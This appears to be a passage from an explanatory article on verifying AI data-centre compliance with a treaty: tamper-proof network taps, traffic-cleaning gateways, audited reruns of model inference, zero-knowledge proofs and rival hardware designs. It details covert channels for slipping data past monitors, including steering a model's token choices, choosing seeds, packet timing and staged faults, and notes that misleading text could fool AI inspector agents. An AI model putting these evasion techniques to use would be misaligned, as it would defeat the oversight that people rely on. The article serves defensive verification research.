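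The prover commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to fool programs that nobody has written yet. Keeping the records takes a lot of storage. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token (a word or part of a word) leaves the data centre in about 200 bytes of packaging. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, the 10,000 GPUs in the example would send out 4 gigabytes a second, or about 126,000 terabytes a year. The packaging is repetitive and should compress well, and they expect storage to cost a negligible fraction of the data centre's price.

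### Why each state can rely on its own processors

The tap effectively belongs to the verifier, but it handles all the prover's secrets. The prover accepts this because the splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. Each piece of data has only one correct hash, so the prover would notice if the tap hid a message in a hash.

Cankaya also wants the taps to sign their hashes. The states would need a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. The method used for AMD's attestations would be unsuitable, because its signatures include a random number that could carry hidden data.

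The tap might also hide a message in the light by slightly changing its wavelength or the intervals between pulses. To prevent this, the prover installs a gateway that converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends it on as new pulses of light, timed by the prover. The gateway could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's device. Each state uses its own processor to check the device it distrusts.

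Requiring the two computers in the isolated room to agree serves the same purpose. The prover's computer cannot approve a forbidden job alone, and the verifier's computer cannot send out the prover's secrets in place of a verdict. With enclaves from two rival makers, either government might gain access to one through its own maker. The verifier's computer in the isolated room also has full access to the model, but the room is guarded and its only output is a message that the prover can predict and check.

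Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either state to examine fully. Cankaya therefore divides each state's computer into two parts: a small processor that the state trusts and a fast chip that it doesn't. The small processor passes a job's inputs to the fast chip but withholds the answer the prover recorded. The fast chip returns its own answer, and the small processor compares the two. A doctored chip can't copy the prover's answer because the small processor never sends it.

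This protection could fail if the prover had tampered with the verifier's fast chip in advance. Because a user's question is free text, the prover could hide the false answer in it for the compromised chip to copy. Using fast chips from several suppliers would make this attack harder.

Trusting one's own processors also takes work. Cankaya says a state should never rely on a chip it did not make and assemble at home. Security agencies have needed years and expensive facilities to protect the supply chains of their own processors. But the small processors have simple tasks, such as comparing bits, so they should not require the most advanced factories.

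Both states must inspect only the parts that control where information can go:

- **Splitters.** The simplest kind consists of two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.
- **One-way links.** The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The prover can fit splitters on either side to check that no light travels backwards.
- **Enclosures.** Walls, filters and shielding stop anyone from routing data around the taps.

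None of these parts contains logic that could run secret instructions. They are also cheap enough to replace that either state could pull one out without warning and take it to a laboratory. Destructively inspecting a sample of GPUs costs far more and might still miss a back door.

Under this design, a prover that fits an interposer to its own server's memory can still forge an attestation, but it cannot change a hash that the verifier already holds. It would have to attack the tap or find another way to get data out of the building.

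### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

A hash records what left the data centre, but innocent-looking traffic can still carry hidden results. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove the places in the traffic where a prover could hide them. The device sits between the data centre's internal network and the outside world, where it cleans and hashes the traffic.

Every network packet has a header with some fields that a computer can fill with almost any number. A prover could use these fields to send out parts of a secret model. The device overwrites them with random numbers, but whoever chose those numbers could use them to send messages too. The two states therefore generate each number together. The prover picks a random p and the verifier a random v, and each sends the other a sealed commitment to its choice. Only then do they reveal the numbers and combine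 them bit by bit:

r = p ⊕ v.

Neither state can adjust its number after learning the other's, so r is random as long as at least one of them chose honestly. Both can check through the splitters that the device used r.

Timing can also carry messages. The device holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. A 100-gigabit link could send up to 625,000 small packets in that time, so a prover could convey log₂ 625,000, or about 19 bits, in each interval by choosing how many to send. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. Fixing both the number and the order removes most of this capacity.

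The largest remaining leak is the AI model's output. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, so a prover could steer the choices to encode a secret. AI companies worry that thieves could smuggle out model weights the same way. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a company can limit most uploads from its servers but not its chatbot's answers, which can amount to a terabyte a day. Their solution resembles Cankaya's audit. A server logs every input and output along with the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. A separate server reruns a random subset with a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate large differences.

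Once the verifier knows the seed, the model's output is nearly fixed, but small rounding differences still let a prover change some tokens undetected. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from this work that a prover could leak about 0.1 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checks the output. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, all generating text, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 10,000 GPUs in the example could leak 2 megabits per second, so the theft would take about 46 days. If the states could limit the leak to 1 kilobit per second, it would take more than 250 years.

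The prover must not be free to choose the seed. If it were, it could generate an answer with each of 1,024 seeds and send the one that happened to encode the ten bits it wanted. The states could produce seeds with the same joint method they use for packet headers.

A prover could also stage hardware failures and signal through the moment an answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would let it send out only about 1,000 bits a day from 200,000 GPUs if it kept to the normal failure rate. They do not limit what the prover can send in, because users' questions are free text.

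### Two designs that check the work differently

The FlexHEG project would put a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In the version its designers examine most closely, an "interlock" gives this processor direct access to the data moving in and out of the chip. The processor could therefore block data for a forbidden job, whereas Cankaya's system detects the job afterwards.

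But both states would have to trust the guarantee processor. The same problem defeated the nuclear information barriers, and here the electronics would have a much more demanding task and, in the example, there would be 10,000 devices to protect. The processor's designers want to publish the design, but publication alone would not prove that a factory had followed it.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, is closer to Cankaya's approach. The verifier places an interlock around the prover's computers, and the interlock records commitments to the encrypted traffic. From time to time the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.

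The usual measure of information makes "well" precise. If the permitted computation gives probability p to the token that the prover actually sent, the unexplained information is

−log₂ p bits.

A token with a probability of one half leaves one bit unexplained, and one with a probability of 93 per cent leaves about 0.1 bits. The sum over many tokens is an upper limit on how much the prover could have smuggled out. The verifier can then accept imperfect reruns as long as this sum is too small to carry the results of a serious violation.

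The paper proposes three ways to perform the recomputation without exposing secrets:

- The prover recomputes the output on its own hardware inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, so that the prover cannot get help from outside.
- The verifier recomputes it on its own hardware inside an enclosure that the prover controls, so that the prover's secrets cannot get out.
- The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof.

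The abstract outlines a plan for a prototype and reports no measurements.

| Design | Where the check happens | What both states must trust | Can it stop a forbidden job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial enclave | Inside the prover's processors and GPUs | The chips and their makers' keys | Only inside the enclave |
| Cankaya's system | At the taps and in an isolated room | Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | No, it detects the job later |
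| FlexHEG | Beside each AI chip | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Yes |
| Bounding unexplained output | At an interlock, with a later recomputation | Physical enclosures, or the mathematics of a proof | No, but it limits which results can leave |

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the isolated room, because the verifier's computers would never handle the prover's data. But they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, a calculation that ordinarily takes less than a second. Proving only a sample of requests would make the workload more manageable. If the example data centre set aside 100 such GPUs, they could produce about 10,800 proofs a day, and a day without a failed proof would show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.03 per cent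 of the logged requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as long, which would raise that figure to 0.3 per cent, but this extrapolates far beyond the models anyone has measured. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they do not yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly, and most require the prover to publish the structure of its model. The states would still need taps, since a proof covers only the traffic that someone has recorded.

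### What the designs still depend on

Cankaya's audit works best when a rerun gives exactly the same output. This looks achievable for inference. Cankaya has built software that imitates a GPU's rounding for a four-billion-parameter model, and in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released code that makes a leading model's output reproducible, reportedly with little loss of speed. But the prover would also have to explain or restrict everything else that crosses the link, including logins, error messages and temperature readings. Even the way an operating system divides data into packets can vary between runs.

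Training is harder to monitor because the GPUs exchange so much data. The verifier may have to expand the monitored group from one pod to the whole cluster, or tap internal links as well. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, and optical taps on the internal links between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. The internal taps would probably check a random sample of the traffic. Copper cables are harder to tap because an electrical signal, unlike light, cannot be split with a piece of glass. Cankaya expects copper taps to need at least a year of work before manufacturing could start.

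Even a perfect rerun does not show whether the prover used an approved model for a banned purpose. To judge that, Cankaya suggests AI "inspector agents" that read the sampled requests. A request could contain text written to mislead them, and they will also raise false alarms. If they examined 10,000 requests a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the states would have to resolve ten false alarms a day. Checking a model against an approved list avoids this problem, so a treaty that restricts which models may be used would be much easier to verify.

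Guards and sensors remain necessary because the argument depends on data leaving only through the taps, and a prover could try to get around them with a hidden radio, signals on the power lines or even sound. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they handle, and sensors for radio and acoustic signals. Blocking such signals completely is unrealistic, so the aim is to keep them below a few kilobits per second with jammers and power-line filters. Existing shielded rooms do better than this, but manufacturers make the rooms' filters in small numbers and test them largely by hand.

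The isolated room needs stricter protection than the rest of the building. It contains the verifier's programmable computers, which have access to the prover's models, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. A verifier's computer could leak information by deliberately returning a wrong answer, which blocks the result. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit, but a rare fault can carry more if the verifier chooses when it happens. If a computer fails in exactly one of 1,000 audits, which audit fails can convey about ten bits, so 26 faults spread over 26,000 audits could reveal a 256-bit key. The states would have to agree on a limit on faults, and could release results in large batches to hide which audit had failed.

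A prover could also run a secret job in the monitored data centre and send out only a tiny result, such as a password or the answer to one question. At 1 kilobit per second, a report of 10,000 words would take about eight minutes. To catch such work, the verifier has to look inside the pods. From time to time, it could require the prover to fill all of a pod's memory with random data, which would erase any half-trained model hidden there, and then ask for unpredictable pieces of that data. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory and hours for the disks. Power meters might also help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power reading allows and shows how further information could tighten it, but leaves open how useful such sensors would be against a cheating operator.

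None of these designs detects a hidden data centre, so the states would still have to track chips as well.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

Nobody has yet reported a working version of the whole system. Many of its parts exist, but their makers built them for less hostile settings.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices that record trading traffic for the German stock exchange | Taps hardened against a state; tests on the fastest optical links |
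| Secure Gateway Device | A software simulation; an earlier research device that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second but requires trust in its owner | A hardware version that neither state has to trust |
| Exact reruns | Software that imitates a GPU's rounding for a small model | Efficient versions for the largest models and for training |
| Computers that check one another | Aircraft and railway systems that guard against faults; small research prototypes that guard against attacks | A version for AI that withstands two hostile states |
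| Memory checks | Early wiping experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering firm | A test that can tell one server's memory from another's over a network |

The simulated gateway handled about 39 megabits per second, and a single outside link may carry about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised chips to reach that speed, since existing hardware already hashes and cleans traffic that fast. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the results.

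A successful demonstration would still not show that the system could withstand attacks by a state. Cankaya's system has fewer known flaws than enclaves, but mostly because people have been able to attack so little of it. Cankaya says the threat model is one of the system's least developed parts. The goal of installing the equipment within weeks or months assumes that engineers have already finished and tested it.

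Enclaves could still be useful in such a system. On the prover's servers, attestations could support the entries in the manifest. If a rerun failed, a valid attestation from the same moment would be weak evidence of a fault, and a missing one would be a reason to investigate further. A prover with a stolen key could forge these attestations, but they would also have to be consistent with hashes the verifier already held. Enclaves would also still protect the prover's models from ordinary hackers, whom a treaty would not stop. Harack and colleagues likewise treat confidential computing and the mutual checking of hardware as separate subjects.

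In the isolated room, each state could run its inspection software in an enclave on its own hardware to guard against its own dishonest staff. Cankaya describes an existing scheme, Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The scheme relies on enclaves to keep the files secret. If each state ran the same software on its own computer, and the states released an answer only when the computers agreed, someone who broke into one enclave would still have to get the stolen files out of a guarded room.
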